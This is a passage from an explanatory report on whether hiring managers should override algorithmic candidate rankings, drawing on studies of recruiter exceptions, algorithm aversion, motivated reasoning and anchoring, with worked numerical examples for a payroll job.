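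The benefit also depends on the manager assessing something the algorithm didn't. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) models a company in which an algorithm screens applicants and a manager then chooses among them. In the model, if the accuracy of both is held fixed, the average quality of hires is highest when the manager's scores are uncorrelated with the algorithm's. A manager who rereads the same CVs for the same qualities adds little to the ranking.

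A manager's private information may be about availability rather than ability. *Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information* (2025), also a theoretical study, considers a manager who knows which candidates already have jobs. A lower-ranked candidate who is out of work may be more worth interviewing than a higher-ranked one who is employed.

### A test with three colours

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) separated the two explanations by examining how overrides related to later results. They obtained records from a testing company and 15 of its clients, which were all hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job. They could not name the job, but they compare it to data entry, marking standardised tests and call-centre work.

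Applicants took an online test of technical skills, personality, cognitive skills and responses to situations that might arise at work. It was designed to last 30 to 60 minutes. An algorithm turned each applicant's answers into a colour: green for high potential (about 48% of applicants), yellow for moderate (about 32%) or red for low (about 20%). Recruiters saw the colour, and their employers encouraged them to consider it but let them hire whomever they preferred.

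The researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. The median worker left after 99 days, and the first several weeks were paid training, so early departures were expensive.

The firms introduced the test at different times in different locations, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare the change in tenure where testing had begun with the change over the same months where it had not. Their records cover 265,648 hires at 127 locations, with about a third of the hires made after testing began. In the 2017 version of the paper, testing lengthened tenure by just over 25%. *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of an earlier draft, reports a gain of about 15%. The 2017 version reports a similar gain, 14%, in the length of jobs that had already ended.

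These gains were at firms that chose to buy a test, and Hoffman and colleagues caution that firms less open to such tools might gain less. Still, the gains show that the colours contained useful information and that recruiters used at least some of it.

The paper calls an override an "exception". It counts one exception each time a recruiter hires a yellow while a particular green goes unhired, or hires a red while a particular yellow or green goes unhired. It then divides the total by the largest number possible with the same applicants and the same number of jobs:

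**exception rate = (yellows hired × greens not hired + reds hired × greens and yellows not hired) ÷ maximum possible**

Suppose five greens, three yellows and two reds apply for three jobs, and the recruiter hires two greens and one yellow. She has hired the yellow over three greens, which counts as three exceptions. The most exceptions she could have made is 19, by hiring both reds and one yellow. Her exception rate is 3 ÷ 19, or about 16%.

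Dividing each recruiter's exceptions by the maximum number possible allows fair comparison between recruiters. A recruiter with only green applicants cannot make an exception, while one with few greens and many jobs to fill can hardly avoid hiring yellows. The average exception rate was 22%. In the average group of applicants, recruiters hired 23% of the greens, 18% of the yellows and 8% of the reds, so they avoided reds but treated greens and yellows similarly.

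### Comparing the right people

Each of these overrides put a yellow in the place of a green whom the recruiter turned down, so comparing the yellows and greens who were hired is weak evidence of whether the overrides were good decisions. In that comparison, among workers who had left, greens had stayed 122 days on average and yellows 110.

Suppose the recruiter rejected a green applicant who seemed bored in the interview and would have left after 80 days. If the yellow applicant hired instead stays for 110 days, the override gained the firm 30 days, though comparing hired yellows with hired greens makes it look like a loss of 12. The same comparison can also make overrides look better than they are. If recruiters hire yellows only on strong evidence, hired yellows will do nearly as well as hired greens, and the colours will seem to matter less than they do among all applicants.

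Hoffman and colleagues instead compared recruiters. They had records for 445, most of whom worked at locations with several others. They tested whether recruiters who made more exceptions hired people who stayed longer than the people hired by colleagues at the same location who made fewer. They adjusted for the month of hiring, the type of position, local unemployment, and the number of applicants and their colour ratings. If recruiters made exceptions only because they had private information, those who made more exceptions should have had hires who stayed longer.

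Recruiters who overrode the ranking more often hired people who left sooner. When a recruiter's override rate was one standard deviation (about 10 percentage points) above average, the people they hired stayed 6% to 7% less time, or about a week less on a median job of 99 days. The difference between recruiters at the 10th and 90th percentiles of override rates was about 15%. With every adjustment included, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of one standard deviation runs from almost nothing to about 11%, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

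Locations showed the same pattern. Where the exception rate was average, testing lengthened tenure by about 26%. The paper's estimates imply a gain of about 46% at a location one standard deviation below average in exceptions, and only about 10% at a location one standard deviation above. (One sentence in the working paper has this the wrong way round, but its table and charts agree on the direction.)

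Recruiters with many exceptions might still have been right each time, if the greens available to them happened to be weak. To check this, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a recruiter passed over one month and the firm hired in a later one. These people have a record of how long they stayed, so the researchers could compare them with the lower-scoring applicants who got in ahead of them:

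| Passed over, then hired later | Hired first | How much longer the passed-over applicants stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Greens | Yellows | 4% |
| Greens | Reds | 14% |
| Yellows | Reds | 12% |

The 4% difference could easily be due to chance, but the two comparisons with reds are statistically significant. Hiring a red ahead of better-scoring applicants therefore looks like a mistake on average. The evidence against hiring a yellow over a green is much weaker.

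This comparison is still imperfect. Only applicants whom the firm eventually hired have a tenure to measure, and they may be better than those it never hired. Some of them may also have been unavailable at first. The researchers found no relationship between the delay in hiring and a worker's quality, which makes availability a less likely explanation.

### What the tenure result leaves open

The records show hires but not job offers. If every green candidate turned down an offer and the recruiter then hired a yellow, Hoffman and colleagues count exceptions even though she followed the ranking. Such cases would be more common at unattractive workplaces, where people also leave sooner, so they could produce the whole link between exceptions and shorter stays without any bad judgement by recruiters. Comparing recruiters at the same location removes much of this problem. The result also held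 when the researchers kept only groups with at least as many green candidates as jobs, which covered 84% of hires. Recruiters in these groups are less likely to run out of green candidates willing to take the job, though it can still happen.

Recruiters also had information that the colour did not include. For example, some could see from an applicant's answers that the working hours would be a problem. Passing over a green applicant for that reason is sensible, and presumably explains a few of the exceptions. But if such cases had been typical, the recruiters who often overrode the ranking should have hired people who stayed longer.

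It is harder to tell whether the exceptions themselves caused the shorter tenures. A careless recruiter might ignore the colours and also choose badly among the greens. His exceptions would then partly reflect poor judgement, and forbidding them would recover only part of the loss. The comparison with passed-over applicants suggests that the exceptions themselves did some harm, at least when recruiters hired reds. Only an experiment that gave discretion to some recruiters and withheld it from others could separate the two effects cleanly, and Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge that their study was not such an experiment.

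Recruiters who made more exceptions to the ranking did not hire more productive people, so they were not getting faster workers in exchange for shorter stays. The researchers had a direct measure of output, such as calls handled or items entered per hour, for 62,427 workers at six of the firms. The estimated effect of one standard deviation more exceptions on output is slightly negative, and the confidence interval rules out a gain of more than 1.7% of a standard deviation in output.

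But the colours did not predict output either. Workers rated red produced slightly more per hour than those rated green before any adjustment, and the difference disappeared once the researchers compared workers within the same firm. The testing company treated staff turnover as a key outcome when it built the test, so the researchers judged recruiters mainly on the outcome the test predicted best. Turnover is the right outcome for an employer that loses half its new staff in just over three months. An employer whose staff stay for years but vary greatly in skill would need to measure something else before concluding that its managers override too much.

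The jobs were also unusually simple. Workers did essentially one task each, on their own, and the recruiters generally did not supervise the people they hired. Hoffman and colleagues expect private information to be more useful in skilled and complex work, and think managers who see their hires at work have more chance to correct mistaken beliefs. Even in these jobs, the pattern "was not uniform across all managers", Hoffman says in *The Hiring Revolution*, an interview published by the economic consultancy Analysis Group. Some recruiters may well have made good exceptions, which a firm would lose if it banned all exceptions.

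### Where departing from the score has helped

Some of the best evidence that people can improve on a score comes from a hiring study, in which Aka and colleagues tested AI interviews. The recruiters with the more successful shortlists departed from the résumé score because they had better information, as the private-information explanation requires. However, that information came from a second piece of software, not from the recruiters' own intuition.

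The quality of the tool also matters. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua also studied recruiters and found that those who worked with a lower-quality AI learned to interact with it better and improved their performance. These gains came mainly from the more experienced recruiters. This fits the calculation for the first and fifth applicants. When a score predicts less, the predicted gap between two applicants is smaller, so a recruiter needs less outside evidence to justify choosing the lower one.

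Other examples come from outside hiring. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study by Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange in which managers' discretion over performance management proved valuable in a skilled service profession. They also cite Li and Agha, who found that reviewers of scientific grant proposals provide information that CVs and other quantitative measures do not. In both cases, experts were judging complex work they knew in detail. Their position is more like that of a hiring manager who has watched a candidate complete a realistic task than that of a recruiter who has spent two minutes on a CV.

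People can also bring bias back when they override an algorithm's assessment of someone they know. BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment by Lin, Cheng and Humphreys on performance ratings, again not on hiring. When managers could choose whether to follow an algorithm's recommendation, they reintroduced the bias it was meant to eliminate because they wanted to protect workplace relationships. Managers have no such relationship with most outside applicants, but they often do with internal candidates, so an override in favour of a colleague deserves extra suspicion, even if the stated reason seems sound.

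None of these studies directly tests whether managers who override a ranking on their own judgement hire people who perform better. They show that extra evidence can improve on a score, which is necessary for good overrides but doesn't guarantee them.

### Recruiters' own reasons

Recruiters tend to describe their overrides as an exercise of their expertise. Fernandez Cruz (2024), in *How Process Experts Enable and Constrain Fairness in AI-Driven Hiring*, interviewed 42 American recruiters between October 2020 and August 2021. Most used LinkedIn Recruiter, which finds and ranks candidates. The interviews concern sourcing, when recruiters decide whom to approach, so they show why recruiters override a tool's suggestions but not why managers override a ranking when making the final choice.

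Sometimes people override the software because it suggested someone who lacks what the job requires. Such an override corrects a factual error, and anyone with the CV and the job description can check it. *Algorithmic Hiring in Practice* (Li, Lassiter and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 15 recruiters and HR professionals who used hiring software. Fernandez Cruz cites it for the finding that recruiters and the software often disagree about a candidate.

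Many of the other reasons were about how a candidate would fit in. Recruiters looked at profile photographs for signs of "polish" or "maturity". They estimated age from graduation year when a client wanted "real-world experience", and used home addresses to judge whether the commute was too long. A legal recruiter said she would not send her best candidate to interview at a conservative law firm if the candidate's profile had a Black Lives Matter banner.

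Recruiters also acted on what they believed managers wanted. One who hired for a wealth management firm in Asia took a request for people who would "feel comfortable there" as an instruction to find only Asian applicants. Eighteen of the 42 recruiters said management had directly asked them to meet quotas for race or gender, and some searched for membership of student associations to find suitable candidates.

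The law-firm example shows how private information and bias can overlap. The recruiter probably knows which candidates her client is likely to reject, which the software does not take into account. Her override works if the aim is to fill the vacancy. But she is predicting the client's approval and passing on the client's preferences, neither of which shows how well the candidate would practise law. Her knowledge would count as private information in Hoffman and colleagues' sense only if it concerned the candidate's value to the employer.

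Six of the 42 recruiters Fernandez Cruz interviewed kept strictly to the listed requirements. Some of them knew little about the company they were hiring for, and others were under firm instructions from hiring managers. Knowing a company well therefore seems to make recruiters more likely to override the ranking, though the interviews cannot show whether it makes their overrides any better. Recruiters may also have described their own behavior inaccurately.

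Hiring records can reveal patterns that recruiters would be unlikely to mention. Nordic Labour Journal's *AI in recruitment* describes a study, led by the sociologist Moa Bursell, of hiring at one of Sweden's largest food retailers, mostly for checkout and warehouse jobs. Applicants answered questions about the mandatory requirements and took a personality test, and some also took a problem-solving test. An algorithm then gave recruiters a list of qualified candidates.

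People with non-European-sounding names appeared on the list in proportion to their numbers, and their test results were no worse than anyone else's. But recruiters rejected a disproportionate number of them, while inviting women in proportion to their share of the list. Bursell looked only at numbers, so she cannot tell why. The recruiters may have seen something relevant in the applications, but the test results make that harder to believe, and bias is a serious possibility.

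The retailer also ran a traditional hiring process in parallel, in which similar recruiters controlled every stage and produced a more diverse result than those choosing from the automated list. Bursell suggests that recruiters may have their own ways of creating diversity when they run the whole process, even if these are not the most meritocratic. An employer that adds a ranking shouldn't assume that its recruiters will keep choosing as they did before.

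### Losing confidence after a visible mistake

A manager may also override a useful ranking because it was wrong last time. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to make forecasts, such as how well MBA students would do given the information in their applications. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human forecaster. Participants tended to think people were better than the model at learning from mistakes.

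The MBA task resembles selection, but the participants were not recruiters and nobody was hiring. Later experiments, also outside hiring, offer more evidence that people turn away from algorithms after seeing them err than that they dislike algorithms in general. Prahl and Van Swol (2017) gave people forecasting advice from either a computer or a person, and found that bad advice reduced reliance on the computer more than reliance on the person. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people who had not seen any errors gave more weight to advice they believed came from an algorithm. This preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's judgement and their own, as hiring managers usually do. Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people are more willing to use an imperfect model if they can adjust its forecasts slightly.

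Any hiring ranking will make plenty of visible errors. If its validity is 0.4, an applicant with the average score on the payroll shortlist is expected to perform 0.82 standard deviations above the average applicant, but still has about an 18% chance of performing below that average. Roughly two of the ten people on the shortlist would therefore be worse than the average applicant, even when the ranker works as well as expected. Of ten applicants picked at random, about five would be. A manager who hires one of the two and stops trusting the ranking has noticed a real failure, but he has no reason to think his own choices fail less often.

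Aversion of this kind probably does not explain much of what Hoffman and colleagues found. The recruiters in that study rarely saw how their hires turned out. The gain from testing also appeared to grow in the quarters after testing was introduced, although the latest estimates rest on few locations. If recruiters had been losing confidence in the test, the gain should have shrunk. The risk of such aversion is greater for a hiring manager who supervises the people he hires, because he works every day with those the ranking overrated and never meets the ones he passed over.

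## What makes a reason for an override defensible

A manager who overrides a ranking nearly always has a reason. But Hoffman and colleagues found that the more often recruiters overrode rankings, the sooner their hires left, so many of their reasons must have been weaker than they seemed. The employer needs a way to judge a reason when the manager gives it, because evidence of how the choice turned out comes much later, if at all.

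### The broken leg

Even the psychologists who most favoured fixed rules accepted that people should sometimes depart from them. Paul Meehl, who co-wrote the 1996 comparison with Grove, gave the standard example in the 1950s. A formula uses a professor's age, subject and personality to predict a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. We then learn that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would now predict that he will stay at home, however good the formula's record is.

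The broken leg is an unusually good reason. The doctor can confirm it, and it almost settles the question by itself, with no need for a theory about the professor's character. It is also so rare that the formula leaves it out. The payroll company might have a similar case if its top-ranked applicant answered "yes" to the question about the certificate and the issuing body then confirmed that hers had lapsed. Her score would depend on a false answer, and the job requires the certificate.

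Most reasons for overrides are much weaker than this, but managers can easily mistake them for broken legs. When genuine exceptions are rare, even a careful person will mostly find false ones. Suppose that 2 files in every 100 contain a fact that should overturn the score. A recruiter recognises both, but also thinks she sees such a fact in 10% of the other 98. She then makes about 12 overrides, of which 2 are right. If she halves her rate of false alarms, she makes about 7, of which still only 2 are right.

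The way people read files makes this worse. Almost every applicant has something unusual, such as a year abroad or an odd answer in the interview, and a recruiter can easily build a story around it. She may also look harder for exceptions in the files of people she already likes, and she gets little feedback that would correct her.

An override can be sound even without a rare, decisive fact that the ranking missed. If two applicants score nearly the same, modest evidence can be enough to choose the lower-ranked one.

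### Five questions about a reason

A manager can test a proposed reason by asking:

1. Does the score leave this fact out, or get it wrong?
2. Has anyone verified it?
3. Does it bear on how well the person would do this job?
4. Would it count equally for every applicant?
5. Is it strong enough to reverse the order?

Nobody appears to have tested these five questions as a set. Each addresses a known way that overrides go wrong. If the answer to any of them is "no", the reason does not support the override as a prediction of performance.

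A manager who overrides a ranking because of a fact the score already includes counts that fact twice. For example, he might prefer the fifth-ranked applicant because she has eight years of payroll experience, when her score already includes points for those years. He can check for this only if he knows what goes into the score, so any override based on the CV is hard to justify when the vendor will not disclose the inputs.

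Different facts need different kinds of verification. An issuing body can confirm a certificate, and a former employer can confirm dates. A skill needs to be demonstrated, because a CV can overstate it, as some CVs apparently did in the experiments by Aka and colleagues. The closest thing to verifying an impression from an interview is having a second interviewer mark the same answers separately.

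A manager who says a fact is relevant to the job should be able to name the task it affects. "She has run the year-end tax return for 400 staff" is relevant if the new administrator will run one too, but "She has an impressive background" names no task. Even a connection that sounds obvious may be weak in practice, as it is between years of experience and job performance.

Equal treatment requires the manager to look for the same fact in the other applicants' files. If he calls a former supervisor of the fifth-ranked applicant and hears praise, he has still learned nothing about the first-ranked applicant, whose supervisor might have praised her just as warmly. He can also ask whether he would have chosen another applicant because of the same fact if it had been in her file.

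### How much new evidence reverses a rank

The last question has a numerical answer if the manager's evidence is a measurement, such as an interview mark. For example, the first and fifth of 200 applicants typically have ranking scores about 0.75 standard deviations apart. If both have had the same structured interview, the manager can calculate how much better the fifth must have done in it to be the better choice.

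Regression, the standard method of predicting one quantity from several others, gives each measure a weight:

**predicted performance = weight on score × score + weight on interview × interview mark**

Both measures are in standard deviations from the average applicant. The weights depend on the two validities and on the correlation between score and interview mark:

**weight on score = (validity of score − validity of interview × correlation) ÷ (1 − correlation²)**

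Exchanging the two validities gives the weight on the interview.

Suppose each measure has a validity of 0.4 and their errors are independent, so they correlate only because both reflect real performance. The correlation between them is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Each weight is (0.4 − 0.4 × 0.16) ÷ (1 − 0.16²), or about 0.345. Since the weights are equal, a lead in the interview makes up for an equal deficit in the score, so the fifth applicant has to interview 0.75 standard deviations better than the first.

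If the interview's validity is only 0.2, the correlation falls to 0.08. The weight on the score is about 0.386 and the weight on the interview about 0.169, so a point of score is worth almost 2.3 times as much as a point of interview. The fifth applicant now needs a lead of 0.75 × 2.3, or about 1.7 standard deviations. (The comparison of managers with private information gave slightly different thresholds, 0.8 and 1.6, because it treated impressions as unrelated to the score.)

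Suppose interview marks have a standard deviation of 12 points out of 100. To overtake the first applicant in predicted performance, the fifth applicant must score 9 points more in the interview if its validity is 0.4, and about 21 more if it is 0.2. If the first applicant gets an average mark and the fifth scores 12 points more, a validity of 0.4 gives the fifth a predicted performance of 1.03 against the first's 0.95, which supports choosing the fifth. A validity of 0.2 gives the fifth 0.94 against 1.06, which supports choosing the first.

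The calculation works for any gap in score and any new evidence that the manager can measure. This table keeps the score's validity at 0.4 and gives the lead that the lower-ranked applicant needs, in standard deviations:

| Choice | Gap in score | Evidence with validity 0.4 | Validity 0.2 | Validity 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14th over 10th | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| 2nd over 1st | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.78 | 1.60 |
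| 5th over 1st | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.71 | 3.54 |
| 10th over 1st | 1.08 | 1.08 | 2.47 | 5.09 |

If two applicants are otherwise alike, one leads the other by 3.54 or more in fewer than 1 case in 100. Evidence with a validity of 0.1 should therefore almost never move the fifth applicant above the first, though it can be a reasonable basis for choosing between the 10th and the 14th.

An employer with no records of its own can start from the averages that Sackett and colleagues give, 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. These are close to the two cases worked out above. One applicant has to do extremely well compared with another in an unstructured interview before the result justifies passing over four people.

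The result depends on three assumptions. Performance must rise in a straight line with both measures, both validities must refer to the same kind of performance, and the errors must be independent. Independence is the easiest to break. An interviewer who has seen the score may mark the higher-ranked applicant more generously, or people who present themselves well may get higher marks from both the ranker and the interviewer. If this raises the weaker interview's correlation with the score from 0.08 to 0.5, the interview's weight becomes (0.2 − 0.4 × 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5²), which is zero. The interview then adds nothing to what the score already predicts, so no lead in it would justify an override.

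If the company has interview marks for all ten finalists, it can calculate each finalist's weighted total and rank them again. The manager's evidence then counts for every finalist at a fixed weight, and he needs an override only for facts that neither measure includes.

### Six hard cases

A misread foreign degree is the easiest of these cases. Suppose the 14th-ranked applicant has a German Diplom, a university degree, and the software has recorded it as a short vocational course. The score is based on an error, the company can check the degree, and the software's weights already treat degrees as relevant. The recruiter can correct the entry and run the score again instead of guessing how much the mistake matters. If the correction adds six points, the applicant rises from 71 to 77 and makes the shortlist without an override. Equal treatment then requires checking the other applicants' files,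 including those nobody has opened, because the software has probably misread the same qualification in some of them.

A career gap with a documented cause is a harder case. Suppose the ranker deducts eight points for two years without a job, and the applicant can show that she spent them caring for her father. This rules out one unfavourable explanation for the gap, that nobody wanted to hire her. It does not show that she would do better than an applicant with no gap, so it supports restoring the eight points and no more. Other applicants may have had equally good reasons for their gaps and not thought to mention them. If the company has no evidence that gaps predict poor work, it should drop the deduction for everybody. If it worries that her knowledge of tax rules is out of date, it can give all the finalists the same short exercise.

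The question about the job can also mislead a manager. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, researchers discuss caring responsibilities, which people can hardly control but which may seem relevant to a job that involves overtime. They found that people judging whether a hiring decision was fair relied more on relevance than on control, and they warn that this can help people justify discriminating against carers. A manager who passes over the same applicant because "payroll is busy at month end" is guessing her availability from her family life. If the job requires late evenings, he can ask every finalist whether they can work them. Validity figures can't settle whether an employer may then exclude people who can't, which is partly a question of law and of what the employer owes to people with families.

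"Culture fit" is usually neither verifiable nor relevant to the job. The phrase may mean that the applicant would cooperate with colleagues, or that she resembles them. Some of Fernandez Cruz's recruiters relied on profile photographs, which are poor evidence of cooperation. Instead of relying on "fit", the manager can specify the behaviour he wants. For example, if the payroll office takes calls from people who have been paid wrongly, he can ask all finalists how they handled an angry caller and mark the answers against a guide.

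The weight of an internal referral depends largely on what the colleague has seen of the applicant's work. A colleague who supervised her payroll work for two years has information that the CV score almost certainly lacks, while one who only plays tennis with her knows little that is relevant. Even a well-informed referral creates a problem of equal treatment, because most applicants know nobody at the company. The manager can reduce this problem by asking a former supervisor of each finalist the same questions, but he cannot remove it entirely, since a colleague may speak more frankly than an outsider and may also want to help a friend. An employer who simply wants to reward staff for recommending people is making a choice about values, and that choice tends to favour applicants who move in the same circles as current staff.

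When two applicants are nearly tied, the manager needs less evidence to override the ranking, but he still needs some. A small, verified advantage is enough to justify choosing the 11th applicant over the 10th. But because he gives up little predicted performance, he may also feel free to choose for a reason that would fail the other questions. If he does that in every near tie and always leans the same way, the effect on one group of applicants can be large even though no single choice looks wrong. When he has no relevant evidence, he can apply a tie-break that the company chose in advance, or draw lots.

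The wish to hire a wider range of people combines two reasons. The first is to learn how people such as shop managers would do in payroll, which is the benefit that *Hiring as Exploration* describes. This reason is about prediction, though it concerns future applicants more than this one, and it works best as a standing rule, such as reserving one interview place in ten for people with unfamiliar backgrounds. The second is fairness or representation, where the employer wants its staff to include more people from a group it has seldom hired. The five questions cannot be used to judge this second reason, because the employer isn't claiming that the lower-ranked applicant will perform better. If the group is legally protected, the country's law determines whether the employer may consider membership at all. Whichever reason applies, the manager should state it. If he claims instead that the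 applicant's communication skills decided it, nobody can properly assess the choice, and he may come to believe the claim himself.

### Reasons that follow the preference

People can choose a candidate first and find the reason afterwards without noticing. *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six studies in which participants made decisions about jobs and college admissions, some involving gender and others race. Participants sometimes favoured their own group and sometimes another, and they justified biased choices by inflating the value of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had. Norton and colleagues call this casuistry, and conclude that it lets people appear unbiased to themselves as well as to others.

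The two finalists from the earlier example show how easily a manager can justify an override. Anna (80 on the test, 50 in the interview) beats Bea (60 on both) if the two marks count equally. A manager who prefers Bea can say that payroll is mainly about dealing with people and give the interview more than two-thirds of the weight, which puts Bea ahead. If Anna's two marks were reversed, he could say that payroll is mainly about accuracy. Either reason would sound reasonable, and nobody could refute it from the file.

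The more criteria there are, the more easily a manager can find a reason to choose the candidate he already prefers. Suppose two finalists differ on six qualities, and each has an even, independent chance of being ahead on any of them. The manager's favourite will lead on at least one quality in 63 cases out of 64, so he can almost always say something true in her favour. A reason can therefore be accurate, relevant and verified and still not explain the choice.

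Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) studied the same behaviour with stereotypically male jobs. Evaluators rated male and female applicants for police chief. The applicant's sex had no effect on how tough or how good at communicating they thought the person was, but it affected which of those qualities they considered important for the job, in a way that favoured the man. Evaluators who shifted the criteria like this also tended to see themselves as more objective. In another experiment, evaluators who committed to the criteria before learning the applicant's sex showed less bias.

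A later partial replication found a very different pattern. In *Creative destruction in science*, Tierney, Hardy and colleagues (2020), including Uhlmann, combined materials from the 2005 paper and a 2007 one by the same researchers in a much larger experiment, and published their predictions in advance. Male evaluators favoured female applicants for police chief by about 0.13 standard deviations, and female evaluators showed no consistent preference. The applicant's sex had no overall effect on the criteria, but evaluators who saw themselves as highly objective shifted them in favour of women.

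Of 194 researchers who forecast the results, 184 wrongly predicted that male evaluators would discriminate against women. Tierney and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that many participants now recognise such experiments and avoid appearing sexist, since those who had taken part in similar studies tended to favour women. The original samples were also small and over 15 years old. Recruiters may behave differently when nobody is studying them, so the new result is only weak evidence that bias against women has disappeared from hiring.

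Research on scientists' hiring has produced a similar reversal. In a well-known 2012 study, academic scientists judged a female applicant for laboratory manager less favourably than a male one. *Are STEM Faculty Biased Against Female Applicants?*, a preprint, reports a replication project made up of three new experiments and a meta-analysis. All three experiments found bias against men, according to Unsafe Science's *REVERSAL*, a post by one of the researchers. They did not test whether evaluators shifted their criteria, but they are a further reason not to assume the direction of bias in simulated hiring.

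Tierney and colleagues did not repeat the experiment in which evaluators committed to criteria beforehand, so the evidence that this remedy works in hiring still comes from the original study. They did reanalyse a large experiment by Ebersole (2019) in which participants read about scientific studies of whether children do better in day care or at home. The studies used different methods and reached different conclusions. Participants who had made no commitment rated a method as worse when its results contradicted their existing beliefs. This bias disappeared among those who had to say which method they considered more valid before seeing any results.

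The experiment supports the idea that people find it harder to bend a standard they have already stated, but judging research on child care is quite different from judging applicants. The participants' bias also came from their prior beliefs, not from wishes such as a parent's hope that day care is harmless. They resemble a manager who thinks that people from a certain university make poor administrators, but not one who wants to hire a friend.

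Setting the criteria early is worthwhile even on this limited evidence, because it takes little effort and works the same way whichever group the manager favours. The manager at the payroll company would write down before the interviews that the test and the interview count equally. He could still choose Bea, but he would have to say that he was changing the weights and explain what he had learned about the job since he set them. If he had a good answer, he would apply the new weights to all ten finalists.

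### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

Experienced managers may object that the five questions reward people who explain themselves well. A payroll manager who has worked with dozens of administrators may sense that a candidate will be careless without being able to say how she knows. Much skill is hard to put into words, and Kuncel and colleagues' point that people collect information well gives the objection some support. An employer that accepts only reasons that fit on a form could lose some of what its best interviewers notice.

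But a manager who can't explain her judgement can still rate every finalist from 1 to 5 for, say, expected carefulness, and the company can later compare the ratings with the errors those people make. If her ratings predict errors that the score and the interview marks do not, they should get a weight in the formula like any other measure. If they don't, her confidence was misplaced. She has to rate all the finalists before the choice, because if she rates only the person she wants to hire, she is making a case for that person and the rating can't be used as a measurement.

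Such a test needs more hires than many employers have. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4 at the usual level of statistical significance, the company would need records on about 47 people. For a correlation of 0.2, it would need about 194. A call centre could collect that many records in months, but a company that hires one payroll administrator a year would need decades. Range restriction among the people hired also makes a real ability harder to detect.

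The objection therefore still has some force when an employer makes few hires and the work is complex. A manager may then have real insight that no feasible test could confirm. But the employer does not know whether she has it, and her certainty is poor evidence because people so often see reasons to override a ranking that do not exist. A reasonable compromise is to treat an untested intuition as evidence with a validity of perhaps 0.1 or 0.2. It can then decide between applicants who are ranked close together, but it should rarely move the fifth applicant ahead of the first. The manager can also use her intuition to choose what to test. If she suspects carelessness, she can give the finalists a payroll run with three planted errors and see who finds them.

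## How a recommendation changes the judgement of the person who sees it

When a manager follows the ranking, his choice alone doesn't reveal whether he assessed the applicants himself and reached the same view or just accepted the ranking. He over-relies on the tool if he follows it when other available evidence should have changed his decision. For example, the payroll recruiter over-relies on the software if she rejects the applicant with the misread German degree while the certificate is open in front of her.

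Agreement between a person and a tool therefore doesn't show that the tool influenced the person. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers judged images before seeing the AI's recommendation, so a change in their choice afterwards showed its influence. The main hiring experiments instead compare people who saw different recommendations or none.

### From the screen to the decision

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to estimate closer to that number, which psychologists call anchoring. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, warns that an interface can anchor reviewers on a model's score. Suppose two finalists for a payroll job have ranking scores of 76 and 72, and the manager would give their interviews 60 and 66 if he had not seen those scores. If score and interview count equally, the second finalist wins by 69 to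 68. But if seeing the scores moves each interview mark 30% of the way towards that finalist's score, the marks become 64.8 and 67.8, and the first finalist wins by 70.4 to 69.9. The manager thinks the score has half the weight, but it has more than half because it also influenced his interview marks.

A recommendation also affects how people read a file. The same review warns that people may put their effort into confirming the model's output instead of assessing the evidence independently. Suppose an applicant has had three employers in four years. A recruiter who sees "Invite" next to her name may focus on her experience with three payroll systems, but might have focused on how often she changed jobs if the label had been "Do not invite". The file supports either reading. The participants studied by Norton and colleagues inflated the importance of whichever qualifications favoured the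 candidate they preferred, and a recruiter could do the same for a candidate the software recommends. A written explanation next to the score may not help, because the interface can make unsupported reasons look authoritative.

Reading an applicant's file takes effort, and the better the software seems, the less a recruiter gains from reading. In Dell'Acqua's formal model, the recruiter sees the software's signal, works out the probability that the applicant is good, and reads the file only if she is uncertain enough to make it worthwhile. Suppose half the applicants are good, and the effort of reading a file is equivalent to a tenth of the value she places on a correct decision. She then reads whenever the probability is between 10% and 90%. If the software is right 75% of the time, she reads 80% of the files and misjudges 1.0% of the applicants. If it is right 85% of the time, she reads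 only 49% of the files and misjudges 1.6%. In this example, better software leads to more mistakes, although perfect software would eliminate them.

In the model, anyone who reads a file learns the truth about the applicant. A real recruiter who often misjudges files might do better to read fewer of them and trust the software.

A recruiter may also have more to lose by disagreeing with the software than by agreeing. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022), a theoretical paper, considers a person who feels an extra loss when they take a risk against a tool's cautious advice and it goes wrong. Suppose that inviting a weak applicant and missing a good one are equally bad for the company. The recruiter should then invite anyone who is more likely than not to be good. But if the software recommended rejection, inviting a weak applicant becomes her personal mistake,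 which we can suppose is twice as bad for her. She will now invite the applicant only if the probability that they are good is above two-thirds. She therefore rejects someone to whom she privately gives a 60% chance, and the company loses the benefit of what she knows. If she were certain about the applicant, the extra loss would not affect her decision.

Generative AI can influence a recruiter before any score appears. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 American recruiting professionals between September and December 2025. The recruiters believed they had the final say, but AI tools had helped define job qualifications, write interview rubrics and summarise conversations with candidates. A recruiter who checks a ranking against an AI summary may not be using independent evidence. Many also felt pushed into using AI by their managers or by applicants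 who were using it themselves. The researchers warn that recruiters, particularly junior ones, may be losing the expertise they need to oversee the tools. The interviews illustrate how this influence can arise, but they can't establish how common it is, because 19 of the 22 participants came from 560 people the researchers approached on LinkedIn.

### When the recommendation favours one race

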